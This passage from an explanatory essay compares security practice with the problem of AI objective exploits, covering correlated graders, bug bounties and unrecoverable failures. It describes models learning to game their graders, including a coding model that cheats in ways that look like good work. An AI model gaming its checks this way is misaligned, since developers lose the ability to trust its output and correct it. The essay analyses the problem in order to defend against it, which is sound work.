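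All four lessons have some value for AI objectives, but training weakens them. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of objective exploits. If the checks fail independently, one exploit in 1,000 gets past all three, but if they rely on the same judge, it could be one in ten. Training then rewards the exploits that get through, so the model may learn to produce more of that kind, which would make the miss rates developers measured before training too low.

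Bug bounties are hard to use for graders because bug hunters need to see the grader, and anything a developer publishes may end up in a later model's training data. A grader written in code is easy to patch, but the patch doesn't change a model that has already learned the exploit, so the developer has to go back to an earlier version of the model or train the behaviour away. Flaws in the models themselves can be even harder to fix. Researchers have known for over a decade that small changes to an image can fool a classifier, and Sinha and colleagues report little progress on preventing it.

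The larger difficulty is that security's approach depends on failures being recoverable. Somebody has to notice the first successful attack, and the damage has to be limited enough that a repair is still worth making. These conditions don't always hold even in conventional security. Nobody can take back a leaked medical record, and Böhme mentions research in which attackers could control when an implanted heart device shocks its patient.

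Developers can recover from many objective exploits. If a coding model learns to cheat and the developer notices, the result is some wasted computing and a delay. But the developer may not notice, because an exploit that fools the judge looks like good work and never prompts a repair. Developers also can't recall a model once they have published it for anyone to download, and an AI system that acts without supervision could do lasting damage before anyone responds. In such cases developers can't rely on learning from the first failure, so testing beforehand has to catch exploits that security teams would normally leave to monitoring and patches.
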